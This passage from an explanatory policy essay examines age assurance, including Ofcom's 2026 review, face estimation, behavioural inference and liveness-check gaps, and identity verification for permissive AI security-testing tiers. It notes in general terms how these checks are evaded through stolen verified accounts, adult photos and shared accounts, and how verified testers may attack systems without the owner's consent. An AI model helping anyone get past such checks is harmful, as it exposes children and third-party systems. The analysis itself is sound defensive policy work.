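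A buffer does not make age estimation precise near the limit. Biometric Update reported that the Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit. According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, the international standard advises against estimation where the law requires an exact age. Estimation suits a 40-year-old who wants to avoid showing a passport much better than a teenager on his eighteenth birthday.

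### Ofcom's review

Britain has tried age checks on a large scale. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July, examined 32 services: 19 pornography sites, nine social media services and four dating services. Users completed more than 69 million checks on these services in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. The figure counts checks, not people, and excludes age inference, which may assess the same user repeatedly.

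Ofcom accepts seven methods of checking age as capable of being highly effective: estimating age from a face, matching a photo ID, credit card checks, bank data, mobile network records, digital identity services and estimating age from an email address. It didn't include inferring age from behaviour, and the review strengthened its "serious doubts" about some of the models that do this.

Four of the social media services relied on such models first. Ofcom asked each service how many users received its child protections, then compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed a significant share of the children using them. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. This finding can't be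 used to judge how well ChatGPT's model works, but the kinds of evidence are similar enough that OpenAI should publish its own results.

Better methods also fail when services apply them carelessly. All four dating services used face estimation, but two did not test whether a live person was in front of the camera, so a child might have passed with a photograph of an adult. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds in a small online panel visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, the same share as before the law took effect. Of the users they had checked, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as children. Together with the panel data, this suggests that the services rarely notice their mistakes, though it could also mean that the checks worked well. The services have since begun to add live-person tests and buffer ages.

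Children can also use sites that don't check ages. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all have age checks, but 47% of the pornography services that children visited in Ofcom's study had none. Only 5% of children said they had used a virtual private network, which can hide a user's location, to reach content or features meant for older users, though some may not have admitted it.

### Stolen accounts, privacy and verified misuse

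An identity check establishes who someone was when they took it. Anyone who later steals a verified security account also gets its looser filter. Physical security keys and short-lived API keys make theft much harder, but they can't stop an employee from misusing their access or lending it to a colleague. Limiting the number of users helps because a company then has fewer people to watch.

An age check doesn't establish who uses the account afterwards. Ofcom thinks many services remember the result of a user's first check, which saves adults from repeating it but also lets a child using a parent's account pass as an adult. Behavioural models have an advantage here because they can detect a change in how the account is used, such as new requests for help with Year 9 homework. A sensible service might use a stronger method for the first check, then behavioural inference to detect when someone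 else starts using the account.

The privacy objection is that adults must give up personal information to do something lawful. An identity document or a selfie can link a name or face to questions about suicide, sex or illness. Inferring age from behaviour requires no documents, but the company must analyse everyone's habits. Some face estimation avoids much of this loss of privacy. In the Australian trial, a system from the company Privately estimated age on the user's own device and sent no image anywhere. A service that only needs to know whether someone is old enough should prefer that to collecting passports. Verified access to exploit tools is harder to make anonymous, because the developer may need to trace an attack to a person.

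Verified people can also turn out to be criminals, since a passport doesn't show what its holder intends. An accredited tester may attack a system whose owner never agreed. In OpenAI's live-website example, approval for the more permissive model established that the user was trusted, but not that the site's owner had consented. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that every test is authorised, but relies on their word for each one.

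The best defense of verification is that it mainly makes people accountable, because the developer records their real names, much as Mill wanted sellers of poisons to record their buyers. Someone who has shown a passport and knows that the developer keeps a record has more to lose from misuse. This argument supports retaining some data on the riskiest work, but it is weaker if the developer can't detect misuse or tell an account's owner from a thief.

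### Who gets to qualify

Whoever verifies users decides who counts as a legitimate defender. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". The US government helps review access to its top tier, so a French bank that wants to test interbank transfer systems with Claude needs a review involving American officials. There may be sound security reasons for this, but the bank has no vote in American elections and may have no court where it can challenge the result.

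Age limits involve the same kind of choice. The British government plans to bar under-16s from some social media services from spring 2027, so those services will have to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, many of whom have no credit card or photo ID. The government could have chosen a different age limit, and measuring teenagers' faces can't determine which limit is right.

Even when a service knows that a user is 15, someone still has to decide whether it should explain how people recover from self-harm. Identity checks also barely help a father who photographs his child for a doctor, because proving that he is the father doesn't prove that the picture is innocent.

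Developers could make decisions about access fairer without lowering their standards. They could give rejected applicants a reason, let someone from outside the team review the decision, and publish approval rates for companies, small firms and individuals. If they remove a user's access by mistake, they should restore it at once unless they have new evidence against the user. An accredited professional body could vouch for freelancers' skills and hold them to a code of conduct, as medical regulators do for doctors who prescribe dangerous drugs.
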